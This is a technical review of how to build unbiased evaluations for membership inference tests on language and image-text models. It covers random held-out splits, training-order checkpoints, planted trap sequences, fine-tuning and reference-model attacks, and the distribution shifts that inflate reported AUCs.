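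Correcting for surface differences can add a good deal of noise. Braun tried to measure how much better a probe separates two sets of texts than their surface differences would allow. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as significant. But when Braun re-estimated the correction with different random splits, its variation was 1.3 to 1.6 times what the significance test allowed for. Accounting for this raised the p-value to 0.0745. Braun's procedure gives no result for a set divided by date, because the two groups are too different to compare.

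Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish how well any present or future membership test works without a proper sample of its scores when the model has not trained on the text. A weighted evaluation replaces that sample with assumptions, and the tester can't check from the texts alone that the blind classifier has found every relevant difference between members and non-members. Sets like ArXivMIA, with a blind AUC around 0.6, at least have enough overlap to try the weighting and see whether the result is stable across classifiers and splits. WikiMIA and WikiMIA-24 have too little overlap for that, so testing a method on them requires different non-members.

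## Taking labels from disclosed training data

Some developers publish their training data along with a random sample that they held out of it. A tester of their models can take members from the training data and non-members from the held-out sample, without using dates. Because the developer chose the held-out texts at random, both groups cover the same years and subjects, as the fixed-model version of the membership game requires.

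### The Pile and the Pythia models

The Pile has an official test split, from which its builders removed documents that also appeared in the training data. Duan and colleagues used this split to evaluate the five common scores on seven of the Pile's sources, including Wikipedia, and on the Pile as a whole. They first dropped any test document that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data, which removes near copies that a search for identical documents would miss. Sample sizes and text lengths matched those in their Wikipedia comparison, except that the whole Pile had 10,000 texts in each group.

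The ranges below cover all five scores on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Source | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| General web pages (Pile CC) | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central | 0.497 | 0.559 |
| arXiv | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.475 | 0.512 |
| Hacker News | 0.512 | 0.565 |
| GitHub | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| Whole Pile | 0.511 | 0.558 |

Only GitHub exceeds 0.6, more because of the 80% rule than because it contains code. Everywhere else, the reference score gives the highest figure. Its 0.558 on the whole Pile is a weak but real signal, because the standard error with 10,000 texts in each group is only about 0.004. GPT-Neo, an older family of models trained on the Pile, gave similar results.

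Newer tests did no better. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 test variants on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, including several whose developers had reported large improvements on date-labelled sets. Across six sources, every AUC was between 0.468 and 0.539. Tests that combine evidence from a whole arXiv paper also barely beat chance.

One reason for the low AUCs is that Pythia trained on each text about once. To study repetition, Duan and colleagues tested 2.8-billion-parameter models that had each trained on 55 billion tokens of web text in total. Some had trained once on 55 billion different tokens, and others up to 14 times on a smaller selection. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes, so the same tests can detect membership when a model has trained on the same text many times.

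A model may not have trained on every text in its training files. The original Pythia models stopped after about 0.9 passes through the Pile, so they never trained on roughly one in ten "members". By the formula for random labelling errors, this shrinks the AUC's distance from 0.5 by about a tenth. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile made more than one pass, so Duan and colleagues could choose the checkpoint closest to the end of the first pass.

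A published held-out set can also differ from the training data. For the OLMo models, Duan and colleagues took non-members from a separate collection of held-out text. On Reddit posts, the loss score had an AUC of 0.46, almost three standard errors below chance. They could not explain AUCs below 0.5 on OLMo. The two sets may have been processed differently, and a blind baseline is an easy way to look for such a difference.

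### Random pools in DataComp and DataComp-LM

The Pile contains only text and is too small to train a state-of-the-art model. Das and colleagues therefore recommend two newer collections, both drawn from Common Crawl. DataComp's CommonPool has 12.8 billion images with captions, and DataComp-LM's pool has 240 trillion tokens of text. For research groups with less computing power, their builders drew smaller pools at random from the full ones and trained models on them.

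| Pool | Size | Share of the full pool | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool medium | 128 million pairs | 1% | Image-text model (ViT-B/32) |
| CommonPool large | 1.28 billion pairs | 10% | Image-text model (ViT-B/16) |
| DCLM 400M-1x | 0.47 trillion tokens | 0.2% | 412 million parameters |
| DCLM 1B-1x | 1.64 trillion tokens | 0.7% | 1.4 billion parameters |
| DCLM 7B-1x | 7.85 trillion tokens | 3.3% | 6.9 billion parameters |

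(Das and colleagues give a share of 0.2% for DCLM 1B-1x, but 1.64 out of 240 is 0.7%.)

Anything in the full pool but outside the smaller one is a possible non-member. However, most of these models trained on only part of their pool, because the purpose of both projects is to compare ways of selecting good training data. If f(x) = 1 means that item x passed the quality filter and P is the smaller pool, the two groups should be

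members = items in P with f(x) = 1

non-members = items in the full pool but not in P, with f(x) = 1

Leaving the filter out of the second line would ruin the evaluation. Suppose the filter keeps 10% of pages. All members pass it, but only 10% of unfiltered non-members do. Someone could ignore the model, label every page that passes the filter as a member, and get a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10%, for a blind AUC of 0.5 + (1 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.95.

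This remedy works for filters that judge each item separately. But deduplication compares items with one another, so whether it keeps a page depends on what else is in the pool. To reproduce it, a tester would have to deduplicate a second random pool of the same size and draw the non-members from it. The simplest models to test are those the builders trained on random subsets without any filter, including a billion-parameter language model.

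### Results for models trained on images and captions

Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, used CommonPool to test CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions. The usual attack measures the similarity between the model's representations of an image and its caption, since training increases that similarity for the pairs it uses. Earlier evaluations took members from one image collection and non-members from others.

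Gomez downloaded CommonPool's large pool, kept the 40% of image-caption pairs that matched best, and divided them into files of 10,000 pairs. The list was already shuffled, so each file is a random sample. Gomez set aside 26 files as non-members before training, trained on 40,000 others, then picked 26 of the training files as members. The evaluation used 27,000 pairs from each group.

The table compares this set with an evaluation of the older kind, on a model of the same design trained on the LAION-400M collection.

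| Method | AUC, different collections | AUC, same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier on captions | 0.984 | 0.501 |
| Image-caption similarity | 0.759 | 0.511 |
| Similarity over altered copies of the image | 0.790 | 0.513 |
| Classifier trained on known non-members | 0.935 | 0.501 |
| Similarity with parts of the model randomly switched off | 0.983 | 0.526 |
| Loss and gradient size (Gomez's own method) | 0.888 | 0.535 |

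The fourth method relates directly to date labels because its developers suggest collecting images after the model's release to serve as known non-members. The method then learns to separate these from images it predicts are members. Its AUC fell from 0.935 to chance when both groups came from the same pool.

Gomez reports that only the last method is significantly better than guessing, but the sample is large enough for smaller differences to be significant too. With 27,000 pairs in each group, the standard error is about 0.0025, so 0.526 is ten standard errors above 0.5 and 0.511 is more than four. Several methods seem to detect membership, but far too weakly to identify individual images. At an FPR of 1%, the best of them detected 1.75% of members.

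The same experiment measured how the trace fades as the training set grows. Gomez trained three models for 32 passes each, on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million pairs. The similarity attack's AUC was 0.941, 0.625 and 0.511. Gomez explains the fall with an upper limit on Δ, the average difference in similarity between members and non-members:

Δ ≤ C · T / N

T is the number of passes, N is the number of training pairs, and C depends on the learning rate and other settings. The reasoning is that each pass averages the corrections from all N pairs, so one pair contributes at most a share proportional to 1/N per pass, and at most T such shares over T passes. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the AUC is again Φ(Δ / (σ√2)). An AUC of 0.625 corresponds to Δ / (σ√2) = 0.32. Ten times as much data should reduce this to 0.032, which gives an AUC of 0.513, close to the 0.511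 Gomez measured.

A public training set without a random held-out split leaves more room for error. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a model that answers questions about images and recorded which images it saw in each of three training stages. They chose 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each stage. For the last stage, the non-members came from the training set's validation split. The other two stages had no such split, so their non-members came from COYO-700M, a separate collection of web images from about the same period.

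They then checked the groups with a blind classifier that used only the images. Its AUC was 0.515 for the stage with a validation split, and 0.554 and 0.583 for the other two, both statistically significant. Taking non-members from the same period had therefore removed most, but not all, of the difference between the groups.

The membership tests had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, which Miyamoto and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from guessing. That description fits 0.527 but not 0.407, which is about seven standard errors below chance and would become 0.593 if the sign of the score were reversed. The 0.407 came from the stage where the blind classifier also found the largest difference, so the test was most likely responding to the source of the images.

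### How removing overlap can recreate a shift

Random splitting makes the groups comparable, but the model may still have seen text from the non-members, because web pages are often copied. Suppose a page has 20 copies elsewhere in DataComp-LM's full pool, and the training pool is a random 3.3% of that pool. The chance that at least one copy landed in the training pool is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. A tester who labels such a page "unseen" because it was outside the training pool would be wrong about the text almost half the time.

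Partial overlap is even more common. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out biomedical papers also occur in its training data, as do 62% of those in its held-out court documents and 73% of those in its mathematics problems. Removing the non-members with the most overlap can inflate the AUC, as on Wikipedia.

Duan and colleagues released their code and data as MIMIR, which includes two filtered versions. The mild filter is the 80% limit on 13-word sequences, and the strict filter is the 20% limit on seven-word sequences from their overlap experiment. Meeus and colleagues ran their bag-of-words classifier on both versions and on an unfiltered sample from the Pile. The last two columns give Duan and colleagues' AUC for the loss score on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

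| Source | Blind, unfiltered | Blind, mild | Blind, strict | Loss, mild | Loss, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| Pile CC | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.878 |

On PubMed Central, the loss score and the blind classifier reach nearly the same AUC under each filter. Results on general web pages change least, because few pages have much overlap and the strict filter removes fewer typical texts.

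GitHub's high AUC has the same cause. Code files repeat licence notices, function definitions and HTML tags, so an ordinary file can easily share 80% of its 13-word sequences with other files. Even the mild filter removes many ordinary files and leaves unusual ones. Without any filter, the blind AUC on GitHub was 0.507. The loss score's AUC of 0.678 on code is therefore not evidence that models memorise code better than prose.

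On Wikipedia, the loss score's AUC is well above the blind AUC under the strict filter but close to chance under the mild filter. This suggests that the gap under the strict filter comes from the shift rather than from membership, though a tester who saw only the strict-filter result and the blind AUC might conclude otherwise. Unusual non-members are hard for the model to predict in ways that a count of common words captures poorly.

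Meeus and colleagues recommend the mild version without GitHub for testing new methods. Their summary table says that texts with over 80% overlap are "not removed" from this version, which is evidently an error. They also suggest using a blind classifier to decide how much overlap to remove from other data. Duan and colleagues propose checking candidate non-members from any source against a genuine held-out sample. If the candidates have much less n-gram overlap with the training data than the sample does, they are probably unrepresentative.

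Whether to remove overlap depends on the use. To study what a model retains from a single text, a tester wants non-members with little overlap. But in a copyright claim about a book, well-known passages may be quoted all over the web, so the model may have seen parts of the book even if it was not trained on the book itself. An evaluation without such partly familiar text would give the wrong false positive rate. Meeus and colleagues leave the question open.

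### Searching the training data for a text

When the training data are public but the developer held nothing out, or when a tester wants to know about particular texts, the tester has to search the training data for the texts. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, did this for a digital archive of 20,686 documents on Black history and thought, many of them little known. To test how well language models fill gaps in historical records, they had to exclude documents that the models might already have seen.

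They chose OLMo 2, whose developer has released the training data, and labelled the archive as follows.

1. They split every document into sentences.
2. They searched the whole OLMo 2 training set for exact copies of each sentence.
3. For each document, they added up the matches, counting a sentence once for every training document that contained it.
4. They labelled documents with 100 or more matches "seen" and all others "unseen".

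The search labelled 4,499 documents "seen", just over a fifth of the archive. As a check, Sui and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the first 20 sentences of each of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and had it continue them. The continuations resembled the real text slightly more for the seen documents, with an average similarity of 0.301 against 0.278 for the unseen ones.

The fixed threshold of 100 can mislabel both seen and unseen documents. A 40-sentence letter that appears verbatim once in the training data produces only 40 matches, so it counts as unseen unless some of its sentences also occur elsewhere. An interview the model never saw counts as seen if a single stock phrase such as "Yes, I did." occurs in 100 training documents. Longer documents also have more chances to match, and the seen documents average about 6,700 tokens, compared with about 1,900 for the unseen ones. The difference in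 similarity could therefore partly reflect the kinds of document in each group, just as an AUC on date-labelled text partly reflects the text's age.

The rule was reasonable for their purpose. They discarded everything labelled "seen", so a false match only meant losing a usable document, and they accepted that some matches were probably false. In a membership evaluation, false matches and missed matches both matter. A safer rule would use the share of a document's sentences that occur together in one training document, which depends less on length and is hardly affected by stock phrases.

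Every search rule has its own blind spots.

| Search rule | Seen text that it misses | Unseen text that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the whole text | Copies with different spacing, formatting or a single corrected word | Almost none, unless the text is very short |
| Exact copies of sentences | Edited or differently formatted sentences | Texts with stock phrases or long quotations |
| N-gram overlap | Paraphrases and translations | Code, legal notices and other formulaic text |
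| Similar meaning, judged by a language model | Copies that the model fails to recognise | Independent accounts of the same event |

N-gram searches have a further weakness when they use a Bloom filter, a compact index that can record billions of sequences. The filter stores whether a sequence occurred but not where, so a text can have 100% overlap even if its sequences are scattered across many documents, though this becomes unlikely as the sequences get longer. The filter also wrongly reports some sequences as present, an error rate that Duan and colleagues kept below 1%. An n-gram search is therefore a good way to find candidates, but a tester should compare the text with the closest training documents before calling it a member.

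Membership tests remain unreliable even when texts similar in meaning to the training data count as members. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can add text to the training data can make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen text under this looser definition. This manipulation made existing tests perform well below chance.

Even when the labels are correct, the texts a developer collected differ from those it missed in popularity, length, quality and age. So a tester who builds both groups by searching the disclosed training data still has to match them and run a blind baseline.

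### Which models this works for

Texts can be labeled by searching the training data only if the developer has disclosed what the data were and the data are still available. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public ranking in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed training data. A list of sources is not enough if web links have expired or the law prevents anyone from redistributing the text.

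Developers of open models often disclose only part of the training data. According to *OLMo-Detect*, by Shi and colleagues, the public data for Pythia and GPT-NeoX cover only pretraining, and OLMo 1 adds post-training data for its 7-billion-parameter version. Only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 give full access to the data from pretraining, mid-training (a later stage on selected data) and post-training. With other models, a text missing from the pretraining files could still have entered at a later stage. Outsiders can also repeat part of OLMo 2's training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* so that they could assign the labels themselves.

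The low AUCs on open models may or may not hold for the largest commercial models, which differ in ways that could raise or lower them. Membership is easier to detect in larger models. On the whole Pile, the reference score's AUC rose from 0.511 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.558 for the 12-billion-parameter one. But commercial developers also use far more data than the Pile contains, and more training data makes each text harder to detect, as the CLIP experiment showed. They may also repeat the texts they consider most valuable, such as books and news articles, which would make those texts easier to detect than the average web page.

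A threshold transfers between models even less well than an AUC does. The typical loss on unseen text depends on the model's size, tokenizer and training data, so a cutoff that misclassifies 1% of non-members on Pythia could misclassify a very different share on a commercial model. Testers can use open models with random splits to check whether a new test detects membership at all, but to measure its false positive rate on a closed model, they need texts whose membership status is known for that model.

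## Creating labels by random assignment

A random held-out split makes labels reliable because the training texts are chosen at random. A tester can get the same benefit from the order of the training data, from text planted before training, or from a training run the tester controls.

### Labels from training order

Developers normally shuffle their pretraining data and then train on it in batches. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, has been trained on the earlier batches but not the later ones. Because the shuffle put the texts in random order, the two groups come from the same distribution.

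*CheckMIABench*, by Wang and colleagues, uses this to label data for Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for OLMo-7B.

| | Pythia | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Step 97,000 | Step 400,000 |
| Members | Steps 0 to 97,000 | Steps 0 to 400,000 |
| Non-members | Steps 97,000 to 98,500 | Steps 401,000 to 452,000 |

The non-members come only from the first pass through the data, which ended at step 452,000. OLMo-7B then trained on part of the same data again in a new order until step 556,000, so a text from step 500,000 may also have appeared before the checkpoint. The finished model can't be the target because it has trained on the non-members.

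To check the OLMo data, Wang and colleagues trained four blind classifiers on features ranging from word counts to the output of a BERT model. The classifiers' AUCs were between 0.491 and 0.496, with a standard error of 0.013, so none distinguished members from non-members. The membership tests did little better on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Score | AUC on OLMo-7B |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.505 |
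| Min-K% Prob | 0.504 |
| zlib | 0.499 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.490 |
| ReCaLL | 0.521 |

ReCaLL measures how much the log-likelihood of a text changes when unseen text precedes it. Its AUC here is only 1.6 standard errors above chance. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) reports an AUC above 0.90 for ReCaLL on WikiMIA.

That paper introduced OLMoMIA, an earlier set based on training order, along with a new membership test. The test had an AUC above 0.96 on WikiMIA but was close to chance on randomly sampled OLMoMIA texts. It was nearly perfect on versions of OLMoMIA whose members and non-members came from clusters of texts with different meanings. Random assignment therefore protects an evaluation only if the tester doesn't afterwards select members and non-members by different rules.

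### Mistakes in using the training order

OLMoMIA takes its non-members from training steps 400,000 to 500,000, a range that extends past the end of the first pass over the training data. If that range is taken literally, about 48% of the data in it is repeated. The checkpoint at step 400,000 would already have been trained on about 88% of the repeated texts, so roughly 42% of all its "non-members" would actually be members. For the checkpoint at step 100,000, about 11% would be members.

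The recorded data order can also come from a different training run than the model being tested. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's predictions correlate with the order of its supposed training data. They found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the original Pile, although its documentation says it was trained on the deduplicated version.

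If so, the *CheckMIABench* labels for this model don't show which texts it has seen. A model that makes 0.9 passes through the original Pile in 143,000 steps has seen about 61% of it by step 97,000. It would have seen the same share of the labelled members as of the labelled non-members, so even a perfect membership test would have an AUC of 0.5. A blind classifier can't reveal this error, because the texts in the two groups still match.

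The dividing point must also fall within one shuffled stage of training. OLMo 2's mid-training, for example, adds instruction data and curated mathematics, so the text used before that stage begins differs in kind from the text used after. Copies are also a problem, as they are for held-out splits. Shi and colleagues point out that OLMoMIA doesn't remove non-members that overlap heavily with the training data.

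### Recent text and older text

A model partly forgets what it saw early in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Pythia and OLMo models give slightly higher probability to texts they saw later, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1. If scores are roughly normal and rise steadily with position, a correlation of 0.1 means that a text from the second half of training scores higher than one from the first half in about 55% of pairs, an AUC of 0.55. That is higher than any AUC in the OLMo table, even though both texts are members. At a correlation of 0.01, the AUC would be only 0.505.

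In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same texts at different points in the training of billion-parameter models. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it showed more memorisation than when they appeared throughout training.

The AUC therefore depends on which members the tester samples. *CheckMIABench* draws them from the whole period before the checkpoint, so its AUC averages over recent and older text. Sampling only from the last few thousand steps would probably give a higher AUC, so testers should report the range of steps they sampled.

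Anyone can use this method on a model with public checkpoints, training data and data order. The *CheckMIABench* membership tests took about three days on one A100 GPU. The AUC measures how well a test separates text the model has already trained on from similar text it will train on next. This AUC applies to a partly trained model, and the finished model may retain less of the early text.

### Planted text

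Someone who can add text to the training data can create two matching sets of passages and insert only one. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* with CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code.

1. They had another model, LLaMA-2 7B, generate sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, ranging from predictable to very unpredictable.
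2. They inserted each sequence at random places in one public-domain book, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times.
3. The developers included these books in CroissantLLM's training data, and the model went through them twice.
4. For non-members, they generated more sequences in the same way with a different random seed and left them out.

The table gives the AUC for sequences of 100 tokens, with 500 members and 500 non-members. The ratio score is the target model's loss divided by LLaMA-2 7B's loss.

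| Times inserted | Ratio | Loss | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.482 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 0.639 | 0.562 | 0.546 |
| 1,000 | 0.748 | 0.611 | 0.599 |

Shorter sequences were harder to detect. With 25 tokens, even 1,000 insertions gave an AUC of at most 0.557.

In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues later ran a blind classifier on the 100-token sequences. Its AUC was 0.543 with a standard deviation of 0.037, which is compatible with chance but does not rule out a small accidental difference between the groups. Such a difference could explain the ratio score's 0.550 after a single insertion. The rise to 0.748 is more reliable evidence because only the number of insertions changed systematically.

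In the same experiment, the researchers also added 500 randomly chosen ordinary books to the training data unaltered and left out another 500. Min-K% Prob, averaged over excerpts from each book, had an AUC of 0.524. The same approach had reached 0.88 when Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested GPT-3 on old and new books. GPT-3 is far larger and probably memorised more, so the difference in labelling may explain only part of the gap.

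### Why planted text can be easier to detect

Among the generated 100-token sequences inserted 1,000 times, the ratio score's AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable. The most detectable sequences were far less predictable than passages from real books. Generated sequences also have few near-copies elsewhere in the training data, whereas a news story may share much of its text with other pages.

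The way the text is produced can also favour particular tests. LLaMA-2 7B both generated the sequences and served as the reference model for the ratio score, which may have improved that score's results. A test that relies on a text's meaning may do badly on near-nonsense. A ranking of tests on planted sequences may therefore not hold for ordinary pages.

*Hubble* avoids some of these problems by inserting ordinary-looking texts into the training data, including passages from little-read Project Gutenberg books, templated biographies and exam questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed training documents that already contained it. These are the AUCs for their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, where the non-members are the texts assigned to appear 0 times.

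| Times inserted | Book passages, loss | Book passages, Min-K%++ | Exam questions, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 |

The loss score has an AUC of 0.629 when all the inserted book passages are pooled, but this number depends on how many passages the researchers assigned to each level of repetition. The relevant figure for a page that appeared once is 0.539, the AUC for passages inserted once. Even these passages differ slightly from ordinary documents, because the software never split them between two training sequences, whereas it does split other text.

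Some of the planted passages came from Wikipedia articles about events after the base corpus ended. Wei and colleagues used the date to make it less likely that the corpus already contained the text, then selected at random which passages to insert. Dates can thus help avoid text already in the corpus without creating a time gap between members and non-members.

### Who can plant text

A developer can plant text with almost no extra compute during a training run that would happen anyway. The books containing planted sequences made up less than 0.04% of the tokens in CroissantLLM's training run, which used 240 A100s for 17 days. The whole *Hubble* project used 200,000 GPU-hours, but its models are public, so other researchers need compute only to run their tests on them.

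A website owner can also plant text without the developer's help. Suppose the owner generates 1,000 sequences, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 private. If a model was not trained on the published sequence, that sequence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score. The owner can therefore conclude that the model was trained on the sequence only if it scores highest, and know the false positive rate of this test even though the training data are secret.

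The owner has to plant the sequence before the developer collects the page, so the method does not work for models that already exist. The page must also pass the developer's filters, and a developer that removes repeated passages may delete the sequence. The sequence can be hidden from readers. Meeus and colleagues put one in a web page's code and confirmed that a crawler still picked it up.

The AUC in these experiments measures how well a test detects a given kind of text after a given number of repetitions. A high score for a planted sequence is evidence that the developer used a page containing it, but it provides little evidence about whether the same test would detect the owner's ordinary articles.

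### Fine-tuning on a random half

A tester with access to a model's weights can control a small part of its training. Mattern and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on half of a collection of news summaries. The steps for a newer model would be as follows.

1. Collect texts that the base model has probably not seen, such as articles written after its release.
2. Split them at random, keeping passages from the same document together.
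3. Fine-tune the model on one half.
4. Run the membership test on both halves, using the fine-tuned model.
5. Run it again on the base model, where the AUC should be about 0.5.

The last step uses the original model as a control. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5 before fine-tuning, the split or the scoring code has a fault.

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, especially with methods that update only a small share of the model's parameters. The tester can also vary the learning rate, the amount of data or the number of passes to see how a test performs as memorisation increases. In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as an affordable way to compare tests, and note that fine-tuning data are often more sensitive than pretraining data. The resulting AUC is directly relevant to the risk faced by a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient notes, but not to a publisher's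 question about pretraining.

Repeated passes over the training data are one reason a membership-inference attack can score higher. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The AUC of their attack was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. In another experiment, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. At low false positive rates, however, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model was no better after the second pass.

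Fine-tuning sets are also small. Gomez derived an upper limit for CLIP on the trace of one example, which grows with the number of passes divided by the number of examples. Three passes over 10,000 texts give a ratio 300,000 times that of one pass over a billion. The limit is not a prediction, and smaller sets don't always make membership easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for a single pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was lower with 50,000 or 10 million.

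The model trains on fine-tuning texts last, so it has had little time to forget them. A single pass over a random half of a large set of texts, followed by more training on other text, would be closer to pretraining. Even then, nobody knows how well the results carry over to a larger model and a full pretraining run.

### Training many models with a text in or out

The most thorough design trains many models from scratch and lets chance decide, for each one, whether it sees a particular text. The strongest study of this kind is the one by Hayes and colleagues, whose models each trained on a random half of the same pool of web text. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) compares the target model's loss on a text, L(x), with the losses of these reference models, some of which trained on the text and some of which did not:

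LiRA score = p(L(x) | trained on x) / p(L(x) | not trained on x)

A score above 1 means the loss is more typical of models trained on the text than of models that weren't. LiRA compares a model's loss on a text only with other models' losses on the same text, so a text doesn't look like a member just because every model finds it easy to predict.

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each target because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Each model below was trained for a single pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computing.

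| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The larger models trained on more text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were easier to attack. The researchers had expected similar results across the table and could not fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters.

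Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Predictions for individual texts also depended on chance in training. The probability of correctly identifying a given member had an average standard deviation of 0.143, enough for many texts to switch between "seen" and "unseen" when the order of the training data changed.

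This design can give the false positive rate for one particular text, which is the rate a copyright claimant needs, but only for models like the ones the researchers trained.

Training the reference models takes a lot of compute even at this scale. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens takes 11 or 12 days on one A100, so 128 of them take about 1,500 GPU-days. Some attacks need far fewer reference models. RMIA, which compares the target text with many other texts, can work with one or two reference models, but Hayes and colleagues found it less effective than LiRA on their models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still identifies retraining as the main obstacle to routine audits with reference models. Only the developer of a commercial model has the data needed to train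 reference models for it.

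## Reducing the time gap when the training data are secret

Someone testing a closed commercial model can't sample from its training data or control what it trains on. They can still choose old and new texts that differ as little as possible apart from membership, or find texts they know the developer never had. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on open models, where they can check the labels.

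### Matching books on publication year

Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of out-of-copyright e-books, still adds old books, so a tester can in principle compare seen and unseen texts of the same age. For example, a model could have been trained on the library's copy of an 1880 novel uploaded in 2015, but not on its copy of another 1880 novel uploaded after the model's release.

Meeus and colleagues examined a set that several of them had built this way in 2023. The members are books added to Project Gutenberg before the release of OpenLLaMA, an open model trained on RedPajama, and the non-members are books added after it. The original publication years, between 1850 and 1910, are similarly distributed in both groups. A membership test designed for whole documents had an AUC of 0.86 on this set.

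The blind AUC was 0.997. The most predictive words were "gutenberg", "ebook", "online" and "http", which come from the standard notices at the beginning and end of each file. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the blind AUC only to 0.889. The classifier then relied on old spellings such as "mediæval" and on racial terms, including slurs, that were rarer in the later uploads.

The original set isn't public, so Das and colleagues collected a similar one. At a false positive rate of 1%, their blind rule identified 55.1% of members, compared with 18.8% for the best membership test on the original set.

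Matching on publication year controls for when the author wrote, but not for which books the volunteers chose to digitise in a given year or how they formatted them. A tester can remove the notices and standardise the spelling, but the choice of books is harder to correct. The non-member labels are also doubtful, because a book from 1880 may have been on other websites for years before Project Gutenberg added it.

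### Narrow windows around the cutoff

Another way to shrink the gap is to take members from just before the cutoff and non-members from just after it. In an earlier set, only the non-members were close to the cutoff. They were papers from March 2023, just after RedPajama's arXiv data end, while the members were all the arXiv papers in RedPajama, many of them much older. Das and colleagues labelled a paper a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022, reading the years from the citation codes in its source file. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best membership test identified 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

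Meeus and colleagues then limited the members to February 2023. They collected 13,155 papers from February and 16,213 from March. They sampled 1,000 papers of at least 5,000 words from each month and divided the first 5,000 words of each paper into 25 passages. The blind AUC fell from 0.690 on the earlier set to 0.534, with a standard deviation of 0.027.

The table compares OpenLLaMA-7B on this set with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a random split of the Pile's arXiv papers. The ratio score again uses LLaMA-2 7B as its reference model.

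| Score | One-month windows, passages | One-month windows, papers | Random split, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.497 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.525 |
| Ratio | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.554 |

Meeus and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.003 for the ratio score's 0.516, which understates the uncertainty and makes the result look more significant than it is. That standard deviation is about what 50,000 independent passages would give, but these passages come from 2,000 papers, and passages from the same paper resemble each other.

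Das and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best membership test on the one-month set identified 2.5% of members and a blind rule identified 2.7%. The two figures come from separately collected sets and are practically equal. With 1,000 members, a true positive rate of 2.5% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and uncertainty in the threshold adds to that.

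The blind rule used words that were more common in February's papers, such as "pre-registered", "speaker-dependent" and "MMoE". Words typical of March were much stronger clues. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a marker from the template of a computer-vision conference with a deadline on 8 March. These words identify non-members, so they are of little help in picking out members at a low FPR, but they show how much a field's vocabulary can change in a month.

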